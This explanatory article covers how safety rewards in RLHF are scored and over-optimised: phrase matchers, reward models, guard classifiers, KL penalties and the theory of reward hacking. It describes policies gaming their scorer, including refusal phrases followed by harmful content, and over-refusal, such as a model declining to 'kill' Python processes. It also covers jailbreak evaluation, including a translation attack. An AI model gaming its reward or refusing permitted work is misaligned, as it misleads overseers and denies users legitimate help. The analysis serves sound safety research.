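# Hand-written and learned safety rewards in iterative RLHF, and what training on them optimises

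## What scores a model's answers during safety training?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on scores of its own answers. The model writes answers to a prompt, a scorer gives each answer a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers first used RLHF on control problems and on summarising text, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT, as Lambert recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Developers also applied it early on to safety, because they want a model to decline requests that would help someone do harm and still answer the rest.

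No scorer directly measures the true objective, which is what the designers want from an answer. Whether an answer is safe depends on the request, on what a reader could do with the reply and on judgements about which people disagree, and paying people to read every answer during training would cost far too much. Training therefore maximises a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the true objective. In many current systems the proxy involves no human feedback, though the training loop is much the same. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid the name RLHF in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* because their rewards come from programs and other models.

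### The training loop

Safety training starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. Researchers call this model the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over possible answers to each prompt. Training changes those probabilities.

In a safety experiment reported in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models for 300 steps per run. At each step, the model wrote eight answers to each of 32 prompts, an automated judge scored all 256, and an algorithm shifted the model slightly towards the answers with better scores. The next step sampled from the updated model. The judge scored 76,800 answers per run.

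*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, one of two update algorithms that recur throughout the literature. PPO compares an output's reward with the reward predicted by a second network, the value function, and makes the output more or less likely according to the difference. It also clips each update, so once a word has become, say, 20 per cent more likely than it was under the policy that produced the sample, raising its probability further does not improve the training objective.

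*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to remove the value function, which is typically about as large as the policy. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four of eight answers score 1 and four score 0, the first four get +1 after this step and the others get −1. If all eight score the same, the policy learns nothing from the scores on that prompt.

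Left to itself, this process can take a policy a long way from sensible text. Lambert lists repeated passages, sudden changes of language and strings of special characters among the symptoms. The usual brake is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write the penalised reward for an answer y to a prompt x as

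r(x, y) = R(x, y) − β · log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

where R is the scorer's number, π is the current policy, π₀ is the policy at the start and β sets the strength of the charge. An answer that has become a hundred times as likely as it was at the start costs 4.6β. With β at 0.04 that is about 0.18 of a point, which matters on a scale from 0 to 1 and hardly at all on one from −3 to 3. GRPO puts the charge in the training loss instead of the reward, to the same end. The penalty is blind to quality, since it charges for distance whether the movement improved the answers or spoiled them. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still use it as of 2026.

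When the scorer is a trained model, a single pass through the loop has a weakness, because the scorer learned from the old policy's answers and must score increasingly unfamiliar ones as training continues. Iterated RLHF addresses this by repeating the loop. In the scheme that Wolf and colleagues describe, each round samples pairs of answers from the latest policy, has them labelled, retrains the reward model on the new labels (alone or together with the old ones) and then trains a policy against the new reward model. The developers must also choose whether that policy starts from the original model, the last round's result or a blend. The iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* also resets the reference point for the KL penalty each round, so that the penalty applies only to how far the policy has moved since that round began. If the scorer is a fixed program, there is nothing to retrain,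 so a further round only trains the policy for longer.

### Four kinds of scorer

The simplest scorer is a program that looks for phrases. Yao and colleagues, who trained models that answer questions about images, listed eleven phrases such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "unable to", and counted any answer containing one of them as a refusal. In their simplest reward, a refusal scored +3.0 on a risky prompt and any other answer scored −3.0; on a harmless prompt, a refusal scored −1.5 and any other answer +1.5. The reward also included small adjustments for length and repetition. The researchers chose the phrases and points themselves, but a large language model labelled each prompt as risky or harmless before training began. The rules of such a hand-written scorer are fixed in advance, and anyone can read them in a minute or change them by editing a few lines.

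A learned reward model begins with comparisons. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and developers then fit a neural network to many such choices, usually a language model with one added layer that outputs a single number. The standard link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(x, y₂) − R(x, y₁)))

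Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of three raises it to 95. Fitting adjusts the network to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score would not change the probabilities, and a score of 2 cannot by itself mean "safe".

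A learned reward model relies on the judgement of annotators, whose instructions may leave much open. Their comparisons determine how it scores answers, and nobody can find a rule inside the network to read or correct, so changing what it rewards requires new labels. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from OpenAI in which some annotators preferred replies about self-harm that included a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people elsewhere. Fixing such problems often requires relabelling the data or collecting more.

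Safety classifiers, also called guard models, answer a narrower question. Lee and colleagues used a commercial one called Jev, which returns the probability that the answer to a yes/no question is yes. One question was whether a response meaningfully helps to cause harm, another whether it declines or deflects the request. On harmful prompts the reward was

r = 1 − p(harmful)

and on harmless ones it was 1 − p(refusal). A response with a 5 per cent probability of harm thus scored 0.95. In a cruder variant, a response to a harmful prompt got 1 if the probability of harm was below one half and 0 otherwise.

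A classifier's judgement comes from whoever built it and chose its training examples, often a different organisation from the one training the policy. The team using it can word the questions, at least with a judge like Jev, and Lee and colleagues froze theirs before training. A person can read the question but gets no reasons with the score. Running a classifier is cheap. Lee and colleagues rescored 4,324 test items with a new version of Jev for 14 US cents. Changing what the classifier counts as harmful requires retraining or replacing it, and a vendor can release a new version on its own schedule.

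The fourth approach puts the designers' wishes in writing and has a language model apply them. Mu and colleagues broke their safety policy into short statements that are true or false of an answer, such as that it contains a short apology, that it is judgemental towards the user, or that it complies with the request. A second language model, the grader, gives the probability that each statement is true. The reward from the rules is a weighted sum of such probabilities:

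w₁·p₁ + w₂·p₂ + …

For a request the model should refuse, the reward might give "refuses" a weight of +1 and "complies" a weight of −2. An answer that the grader scores 0.9 for refusing and 0.1 for complying then gets a reward of 0.7 (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2).

When an LLM grades answers against written rules, policy writers decide what a good answer contains, and the grader scores whether a given answer contains it. A person can read the rules and their weights, but can't read the grader's reasons for a score of 0.9. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* presents easy editing as a main advantage, because a team can add or change a rule without collecting preference data again. The grader still has to be able to judge answers against the new rule, and, as with a change to any scorer, the model has to be retrained before users see any difference.

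Researchers use the name "rule-based reward" for two different things. In *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, it means a program that compares generated code with the known correct fix. OpenAI's rule-based rewards depend on a language model's assessment of each answer and on weights that OpenAI fitted to ranked examples. Because they are partly learned, they can fail in ways that a fixed program cannot. The terms "hand-written scorer" and "LLM-graded rules" distinguish the two.

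### One request, three answers

Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's flat while she is away. One answer gives safe advice, suggesting that the user ring her or the building manager and warning that going in without permission may be a crime. Another is a flat refusal, "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that." A third explains how to defeat the lock. The first row below uses the points from Yao and colleagues for a risky prompt, without the small adjustments. The other figures are invented to show the form each score takes.

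| Scorer | Safe advice | Flat refusal | Harmful instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | −3.0 | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Learned reward model | 1.2 | 0.8 | −1.5 |
| Safety classifier, 1 − p(harmful) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| LLM-graded rules, "refuses" +1, "complies" −2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 |

The phrase matcher gives the safe advice and the instructions the same score, because neither contains a phrase on the list. The classifier scores those two very differently but gives the advice and the refusal nearly the same score. The reward model's ranking depends on its annotators. These annotators slightly preferred the advice, and by the Bradley–Terry formula would choose it over the refusal about 60 per cent of the time; a stricter group could have reversed the order. The rules rank the refusal first because the rule writers put this request in a category that calls for only a brief apology.

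If the three answers formed one group, GRPO would normalise the phrase matcher's scores to −0.71, +1.41 and −0.71, so training would push the policy away from the safe advice as strongly as from the harmful instructions. It would normalise the classifier's scores to roughly +0.70, +0.72 and −1.41, so training would discourage only the harmful instructions.

### Why refusing everything scores well

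The flat refusal gets the top score in three of the four rows and comes close in the fourth. The same wording would score about as well on any other dangerous request. Safe advice is harder to produce because the policy has to identify what is dangerous about the particular request and leave it out, and a scorer may still misjudge the result. A policy trained and tested only on harmful prompts could therefore reach a perfect safety score by learning one refusal sentence, though OpenAI points out that such a model would be useless.

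This failure is called over-refusal, which means refusing a request that is safe to answer. Lambert gives an example from 2023, when a user asked Anthropic's Claude 2.1 how to "kill" all Python processes on a server, meaning to stop those running programs. The model apologised and said that it should not recommend harming processes. Lambert warns against blaming training alone for such replies, since the instructions a company gives its deployed model also play a part, and he adds that such replies have become rarer. Researchers measure over-refusal by counting refusals on safe prompts that look dangerous. Lee and colleagues used 250 such prompts from the XSTest test and 1,319 from OR-Bench-Hard.

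Harmless prompts in the training mix lower the average reward for refusing everything, but the size of the effect depends on the points awarded. Yao and colleagues used a basic training set of 415 harmless prompts and 234 risky ones. With the points given earlier, a policy that refused every prompt would average about +0.12 and one that answered every prompt about −0.12, although nearly two thirds of the prompts should have been answered. A policy that got every decision right would average about 2.04. The length adjustment subtracts 0.01 per word, which favours short refusals slightly more. In the pool that Lee and colleagues used, 40 per cent of the prompts were harmful and the maximum reward for each prompt was 1. If the judge made no mistakes, refusing everything would average 0.4 and answering everything 0.6.

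## Why does training on a score pull away from what the score was meant to measure?

A policy that learns to refuse everything because refusals score well is an example of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart published the idea in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. Accounts differ on who wrote the sentence quoted here. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) credits a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin, while *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) credits a 1997 article by Strathern on audits of British universities.

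The adage is qualitative, but for a policy trained under a KL penalty, a short calculation gives the probability of every answer at the optimum of the training objective.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, training looks for the policy π with the highest average reward R(y), minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy π₀. Without the penalty, the best policy would always give the top-scoring answer. With it, the best policy is

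π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(R(y) / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train on preferences without a separate reward model, proves this in a few lines. With π* defined as above, the quantity that training maximises becomes

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when π and π* are identical, so no policy can do better than π*.

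Physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists derived it in the 2000s and language-model researchers later rediscovered it largely on their own.

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂)] · exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂)) / β)

This ratio depends only on the starting policy and the difference in reward, not on the true objective. The smaller β is, the more the difference in reward matters. A one-point lead multiplies an answer's odds by 55 when β is 0.25, by 22,000 when β is 0.1 and by 72 billion when β is 0.04.

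If two answers have the same reward, the exponential equals one and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the starting policy as a prior belief and the reward as evidence. In this view, equal rewards give no evidence for one answer over the other, so the prior odds don't change.

### A worked example

In the following constructed example, a user sends a harmful request, and the starting policy has five possible answers: a clean refusal, a safe alternative, a plain harmful answer, a refusal phrase followed by harmful content, and a very rare harmful answer. A phrase matcher gives 1 to any answer containing a refusal phrase and 0 to everything else. A learned scorer gives graded marks that are sensible except on the rare answer, which it badly overrates. The table applies the formula to both scorers.

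| Answer | Starting probability | Phrase matcher's score | Result at β = 0.25 | Learned scorer's score | Result at β = 0.25 | Result at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean refusal | 0.30 | 1 | 0.902 | 1 | 0.802 | 0.118 |
| Refusal phrase, then harmful content | 0.02 | 1 | 0.060 | 0.6 | 0.011 | 0.0001 |
| Plain harmful answer | 0.60 | 0 | 0.033 | 0 | 0.029 | under 0.0001 |
| Safe alternative | 0.08 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.9 | 0.143 | 0.012 |
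| Rare harmful answer | 0.0001 | 0 | under 0.0001 | 2 | 0.015 | 0.870 |
| All harmful answers | 0.62 | | 0.093 | | 0.055 | 0.870 |

Training on the phrase matcher cuts harmful answers from 62 per cent to 9. Tracking only that total would miss the rise in disguised harmful answers, which triple from 2 per cent to 6 and make up nearly two thirds of the remaining harm. They get the same score as clean refusals, so both grow in the same proportion, with 15 clean refusals for each disguised harmful answer before and after training. Safe alternatives get the same score as plain harmful answers and almost vanish along with them.

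The learned scorer breaks both ties. At β = 0.25, training on it leaves the policy less harmful than training on the phrase matcher does, and the safe alternative becomes more common. The rare answer becomes 146 times as likely as it was, but still makes up only 1.5 per cent of answers. When β is lowered to 0.1, the rare answer takes 87 per cent of the probability, and the policy is more harmful than before training. The average score still rises from 0.97 to 1.87, so anyone watching only the score would think the second run had gone better.

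Ties and outliers are failures that respond differently to the KL penalty. No value of β can change the relative probability of two answers with the same score. Even with the penalty close to zero, the phrase matcher leaves the disguised answer at 6.25 per cent, its original share of the answers that contain a refusal phrase. This limits the damage, but only a different score can change the ratio of 15 clean refusals to each disguised answer.

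An outlier's effect depends heavily on β. It overtakes a more common answer once its lead in reward exceeds

β · log(q / p)

where p is the outlier's starting probability and q is the common answer's. The rare answer leads the clean refusal by one point, so it overtakes when β falls below about 0.125. If it were a hundred times rarer, β would have to fall below 0.079. Rarity therefore gives little protection against a small β, and it also makes the problem hard to find in advance. A sample of 1,000 answers from the starting policy would contain about 20 of the disguised kind and, nine times out of ten, none of the rare one.

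The likely failure depends partly on the scorer's range. If a classifier's maximum score is 1 and it gives a good refusal 0.99, a mistaken score can be almost no higher than the refusal's. The classifier fails instead by not recognising some harmful answers and scoring them about as highly as the refusal. A learned reward model's output has no built-in ceiling, so a mistaken score can be far higher than every correct one.

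The formula describes the best possible policy, and real training may stop well short of it. PPO and GRPO raise the probability of an answer only after sampling it or something similar. An answer with probability 0.0001 appears about once in 10,000 samples, so a short run may end before the answer becomes common.

The network may also be unable to represent π* exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that a small β then concentrates the policy on a few high-scoring answers, so answers with equal rewards might not keep their ratio. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this pressure to the goal of maximising average reward, which the KL penalty opposes but does not change.

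GRPO also departs from the formula by dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation while leaving the penalty unchanged. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) points out that this gives the penalty less weight as the answers' scores become more alike. If 96 per cent of answers score 1 and the rest score 0, the standard deviation is about 0.2, and a nominal β of 0.25 acts more like 0.05. Repeated rounds can have a similar effect. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an asymptotic argument that resetting the reference policy k times acts like dividing β by k, although the true reward in its experiments was higher with resets.

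### Measuring the rise and fall

In the worked example, harm falls and then rises as the penalty weakens. Gao and colleagues measured the same pattern in trained models, and their experiment became the standard way to study over-optimisation.

Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human annotators. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised a policy against each one. Throughout, they tracked the large model's score, called the gold reward, but did not use it in the optimisation.

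They optimised the proxy score with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the starting policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives about 5.9 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves to the gold reward:

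best-of-n: R = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b · log d)

The coefficient a sets how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and b sets how quickly the gains shrink. Under the best-of-n curve, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. The reinforcement-learning curve falls more gently after its peak and returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. This curve can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope would be infinite. The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it predicted results up to n = 60,000.

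Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so their gains lasted longer. More training data also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons even the larger proxies did little better than chance. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, so the bigger policy did not over-optimise sooner.

Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in most of their reinforcement-learning runs. When they varied it, the gold reward at a given KL distance stayed the same. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping the run early would have done. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

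Random noise in the proxy doesn't explain why the gold reward falls instead of levelling off. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise. If the gold reward and the noise have equal variance, half of any gain in proxy score is real and half is noise. This effect, called regressional Goodhart, makes the proxy overstate progress, but the gold reward still rises.

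Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces answers outside the range where the proxy's patterns hold. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for instance, a reward model may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps. The rare answer in the worked example is also a case of extremal Goodhart, since its score is wrong in a region that the starting policy seldom visits. The last two kinds on the list, which comes from earlier work by Manheim and Garrabrant, are causal and adversarial Goodhart. In causal Goodhart, a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the proxy, which Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do.

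The curves come from a simplified setting. The gold model's labels contained no random disagreement, and the experiment left out any gap between what annotators choose and what they want. The prompts were general instructions, so the study did not measure safety separately. It also covered only learned reward models, so it does not show that a phrase matcher or a set of graded rules would follow the same curves.

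Later work has filled some of these gaps. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall with openly available models. They also reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. With a single reward model trained on these noisy labels, they had to raise the KL weight to 0.2 to stop over-optimisation under PPO, and this significantly reduced final performance. Ensembles of several reward models needed a much smaller KL weight.

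Gao and colleagues had found no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy may spend. Whichever runs out first sets the limit. Once K passes log M, moving further from the starting policy uses up divergence that the data cannot turn into improvement. The logarithm makes data an expensive remedy. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the achievable gain by about 40 per cent if the law held exactly.

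The theory assumes that true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution, which is a strong simplification. Aouad and colleagues tested it using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, their formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in peak gain, while a straight line explained 57 per cent. A plain log M fitted that proxy almost as well as their formula, so the evidence for the square root comes mostly from the larger proxies. They tested best-of-n sampling and a direct calculation of π* from sampled answers, but have not yet tested policy training or human preferences.

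### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

These experiments describe particular reward models. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether any imperfect proxy could be free of the problem. Let J₁(π) be a policy's average proxy reward and J₂(π) its average true reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

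J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues consider the case where every policy is available, including those that choose actions at random. They prove that a proxy reward is then hackable unless it ranks all policies in exactly the same order as the true reward, or one of the two rewards is the same for all policies.

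Training on a score raises its average across answers, so a gain on some answers can hide a loss on others. Suppose safe advice is truly worth 1, a refusal 0.5 and a harmful answer 0, while the scorer gives them 1, 1 and 0. The scorer never ranks a worse answer above a better one. But if 10 percentage points of probability move from harmful answers to refusals, and 30 move from safe advice to refusals, the average score rises by 0.1 while the average true value falls by 0.1.

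Restricting the available policies can help prevent reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean any combination of three equally valuable rooms. A reward for cleaning only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because no plan that scores higher cleans fewer rooms. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. For any finite list of policies, there is some useful but imperfect proxy that is unhackable. A language model is closer to the unrestricted case, because it gives every possible answer some probability and training can shift those probabilities by tiny amounts. However, the theorem assumes that each answer's probability can be adjusted independently, which a real network can't do.

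The theorem shows that a harmful move exists, but not whether training would make it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and note that hackability by no means guarantees hacking. In response, *Correlated Proxies* (2024) seeks a definition that applies only to reasonable proxies and specifies how bad the outcome must be. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the resulting definition, under which a proxy must correlate with the true reward under the starting policy, and is hackable if the policy that scores highest on the proxy earns less true reward than the starting policy.

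The worked example shows that a scorer can correlate strongly with the truth under the starting policy and still produce a worse policy. If harmless answers are worth 1 and harmful ones 0, that correlation is 0.98 for the learned scorer and 0.79 for the phrase matcher. At β = 0.1, the learned scorer produces a policy that is harmful 87 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for the starting policy and 6 per cent for the policy the phrase matcher produces. By the newer standard, applied to these penalised policies, only the learned scorer has led to reward hacking.

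### When the KL penalty gives no protection

The outlier in that example became common only because β was small. With the outlier at 87 per cent, the policy was 7.8 nats from its starting point, compared with 0.85 nats for the policy at β = 0.25, so a firm limit on KL divergence would have kept the outlier rare. Kwa and colleagues identify a condition under which even a very strict limit fails.

One analysis treats the proxy reward as the sum of true utility and an error. The effect of training on the proxy then depends on how quickly large errors become improbable. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value x eventually falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x, and light-tailed otherwise. The normal distribution is light-tailed, and financial returns are a familiar heavy-tailed example.

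Consider a policy that changes only how often it produces answers scoring above some high threshold t, raising that chance from a tiny q to 1/t. The average score goes up by about 1 or more, since answers worth at least t now appear once in every t tries. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

(1/t) · log(1 / (t · q))

With a heavy tail where q = 1/t³, the KL divergence needed for the same gain in average score falls from about 0.013 nats at a threshold of t = 1,000 to less than 0.00003 at a threshold of a million. With a normal distribution of standard deviation 1, the divergence rises with the threshold and is already about 5 nats at t = 10.

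Kwa and colleagues prove that when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy. If the heavy tail comes from the error and true utility is light-tailed, such a policy is no more useful than the starting policy. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. The formula for π* also fails here, because Z is infinite for every β and no best policy exists.

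They also prove that if error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true utility without bound.

Several common safety scorers cannot produce the heavy tail that the catastrophe requires, because a phrase matcher's points, a classifier's probability and a weighted sum of rule probabilities all have fixed limits. It is an open question whether learned reward models can. Any model that reads a limited amount of text has a highest possible score, but that score could be high enough for the tail to behave as if it were heavy.

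Kwa and colleagues checked two reward models by scoring 30,000 random strings and 16,000 passages written by a chat model. The results were mostly consistent with light tails, with one ambiguous case. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable that using it 1 per cent of the time would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence, but it would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They tested only two reward models and no safety classifier.

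The reassuring theorem assumes that error and utility are independent, which Kwa and colleagues write "seems to be violated in practice". They give an example where errors average zero at every level of quality but are large only for middling answers. Selecting for ever higher scores then picks out middling answers whose errors happen to raise their scores, and true quality stops improving. They suspect a similar dependence is behind the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, since light tails and independence together would have ruled it out.

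A different penalty could close the loophole for heavy tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) analyses one based on the Rényi divergence, another measure of distance between distributions. This penalty reweights answers by a truncated power of their reward instead of an exponential. Under stated conditions on the tail, this mathematically guarantees that proxy reward cannot grow without limit at a fixed distance, but it does not help separate answers whose scores tie.

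### Why low average error is not enough

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error on answers like those it was trained on. Errors on rare answers hardly affect that average. In the worked example, if every harmful answer has a true score of 0, the rare answer adds 0.0002 to the learned scorer's average error. The disguised harmful answer adds 0.012, sixty times as much, although it does far less damage at β = 0.1.

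Before the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML, Lukas, Leon Lang and four colleagues posted a summary on the forum LessWrong of a paper that generalises this. They measure a policy's failure by its regret, the gap between its true reward and the best achievable one, scaled from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. They call a training data distribution safe if every reward model with a low enough average error on it leads to a low-regret policy.

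If the training data give every possible answer some probability, a small enough average error guarantees low regret. But the permitted error shrinks in proportion to the probability of the rarest answer. If that answer has a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing, the average error must be below about a billionth of the reward's range, and no practical reward model comes near that for free-form text.

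For any fixed level of error, many realistic data distributions are unsafe. A distribution is unsafe if a bad policy's answers are rare enough in the data, because some reward model can then overrate those answers enormously, be nearly perfect everywhere else and still pass the accuracy test. The summary gives the example of a chatbot that writes harmful instructions with every space replaced by a cat emoji. A reward model might learn to penalise harmful answers in ordinary prose but never be trained on one in that style. There are so many possible styles that some will almost certainly be missing from the data.

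The result extends to RLHF with preference data and a KL penalty, provided that the starting policy gives every answer some probability and, for each prompt, gives at least one bad answer a low enough probability. Lukas and colleagues expect language models to meet these conditions because they concentrate most of their probability on a tiny fraction of possible answers. The formula for π* shows why the penalty does not prevent the failure. At β = 0.25, an answer with a starting probability of one in 10,000 must score 2 points higher than the clean refusal to overtake it, and an answer with a probability of one in a billion must score 4.9 points higher. If the refusal scores 1 and a harmful answer should score 0, the scorer must overrate the harmful answer by about 3 points in the first case and 5.9 in the second. The required error roughly doubles, while the answer's weight in the average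 error falls by a factor of 100,000.

A scorer with a low maximum score limits this route, because it may be unable to give any answer a lead of 4.9 points. The problem the theorem describes is therefore most serious for learned reward models with unbounded scores.

It is also a worst-case threat, because the theorem shows that a bad reward model consistent with the data exists, not how often ordinary training produces one. Lukas and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks often do better on unfamiliar inputs than worst-case theory suggests. They offer their result as one possible explanation for jailbreaks, the prompts that get a safety-trained model to give harmful answers, and as "weak evidence" that current methods are not mature enough for high-stakes use. It is still unknown how much of the misbehaviour seen in practice comes from this source.

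## What does a hand-written safety scorer teach a model?

A phrase matcher awards a fixed number of points for each phrase, so it can't produce the extreme scores that worst case depends on. Anyone with the list of phrases can also work out a response's score by hand and find out before training which bad responses will tie with good ones.

Hand-written rules are also cheap and repeatable. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) used a list of 30 refusal phrases to judge about 215,000 responses at no cost, and running the check again would give identical results. A model-based scorer takes longer. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had a small language model recheck the maths answers that a program had rejected, and training took 25.7 per cent longer.

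These advantages matter less when the rule has to replace a judgement about content. A response can contain a listed phrase and still comply with the request, or refuse in words that aren't on the list, so the study that used a list of 30 phrases also reported results from an LLM judge.

### What phrase matching rewards

On risky prompts, the phrase-matching reward that Yao and colleagues used scores safe advice as low as harmful instructions, and it doesn't distinguish a clean refusal from an apology followed by harmful content. On harmless prompts, it also matches phrases regardless of context. For example, "If you are unable to open the jar, run the lid under hot water" contains "unable to", so it counts as a refusal and scores −1.5.

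The adjustments for length and repetition matter more than their size suggests. A response loses 0.01 per word, loses another 0.3 if fewer than 30 per cent of its words are distinct, and gains 0.1 if it has more than five words. On a harmless prompt, a 100-word answer that solves the user's problem therefore scores 0.60, while six unrelated words with no refusal phrase score 1.54.

GRPO can magnify such differences. Suppose none of the eight sampled answers to a harmless prompt contains a refusal phrase, and their lengths range evenly from 40 to 80 words. They tie on the main score, so only length separates them. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the shortest answer gets about +1.5 and the longest about −1.5. That is a stronger push than the +1 and −1 that answers get when half the group refuses. The KL penalty discourages drift toward very short answers, but the reward does not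 favour keeping the useful part of a long one.

### Refusal phrases as a measure of attacks

Early jailbreak researchers used the same kind of list to measure whether an attack had worked. They counted an attack as successful if the response did not begin with a known refusal phrase, as Mu (2026) recounts in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*. AdvBench, a widely used 2023 set of 520 harmful requests, came with a version of this test that searched for refusal phrases as substrings.

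The test works badly when a model neither refuses nor helps. One published attack translated harmful requests into Scots Gaelic, with a reported success rate of 43 per cent against GPT-4. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce the result and found the responses mostly vacuous or incoherent. They traced this to jailbreaks often making a model less capable as well as less likely to refuse.

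Five paid raters scored 1,361 responses to 17 kinds of jailbreak, on a scale rescaled to run from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully jailbroken). Phrase matching differed from the median human rating by 0.58 on average, and over nine tenths of that error came from rating responses as more harmful than people did. Its ranking of the jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so the attacks it rated as strongest tended to be ones that people rated as weak.

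Two replacements from 2024 look at content. *HarmBench* (2024) trained a classifier to decide whether a response carries out a described harmful behaviour. The StrongREJECT evaluator asks a language model whether the response refuses and how specific and convincing it is, then computes

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

with both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A vague response thus scores near zero even if it contains no refusal. On the same human ratings, the average error was 0.077 for StrongREJECT and 0.090 for the *HarmBench* classifier.

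Other comparisons with human labels agree. In *JailbreakBench* (2024), phrase matching agreed with the majority verdict of three experts on 56 per cent of 300 responses, where a coin toss would score about 50. GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B both exceeded 90 per cent as judges. Newer evaluators also agree reasonably well with people. When Mu tested six on 400 labelled responses, StrongREJECT agreed with people 89.5 per cent of the time and *HarmBench* 88.3 per cent. The best, JADES, which splits a harmful request into sub-questions and scores each one, reached 92.3 per cent.

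The choice of evaluator still changes results. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks against three open models. The average success rate was 68.3 per cent by phrase matching and 26.8 per cent by a language model following the StrongREJECT instructions. For attacks that translate the request into a less common language, the two figures were 96.0 and 2.7 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels to show which evaluator was right in each case, but they read 50 of one model's responses to the translation attacks. In 31 of them, the model had only translated the request back into English.

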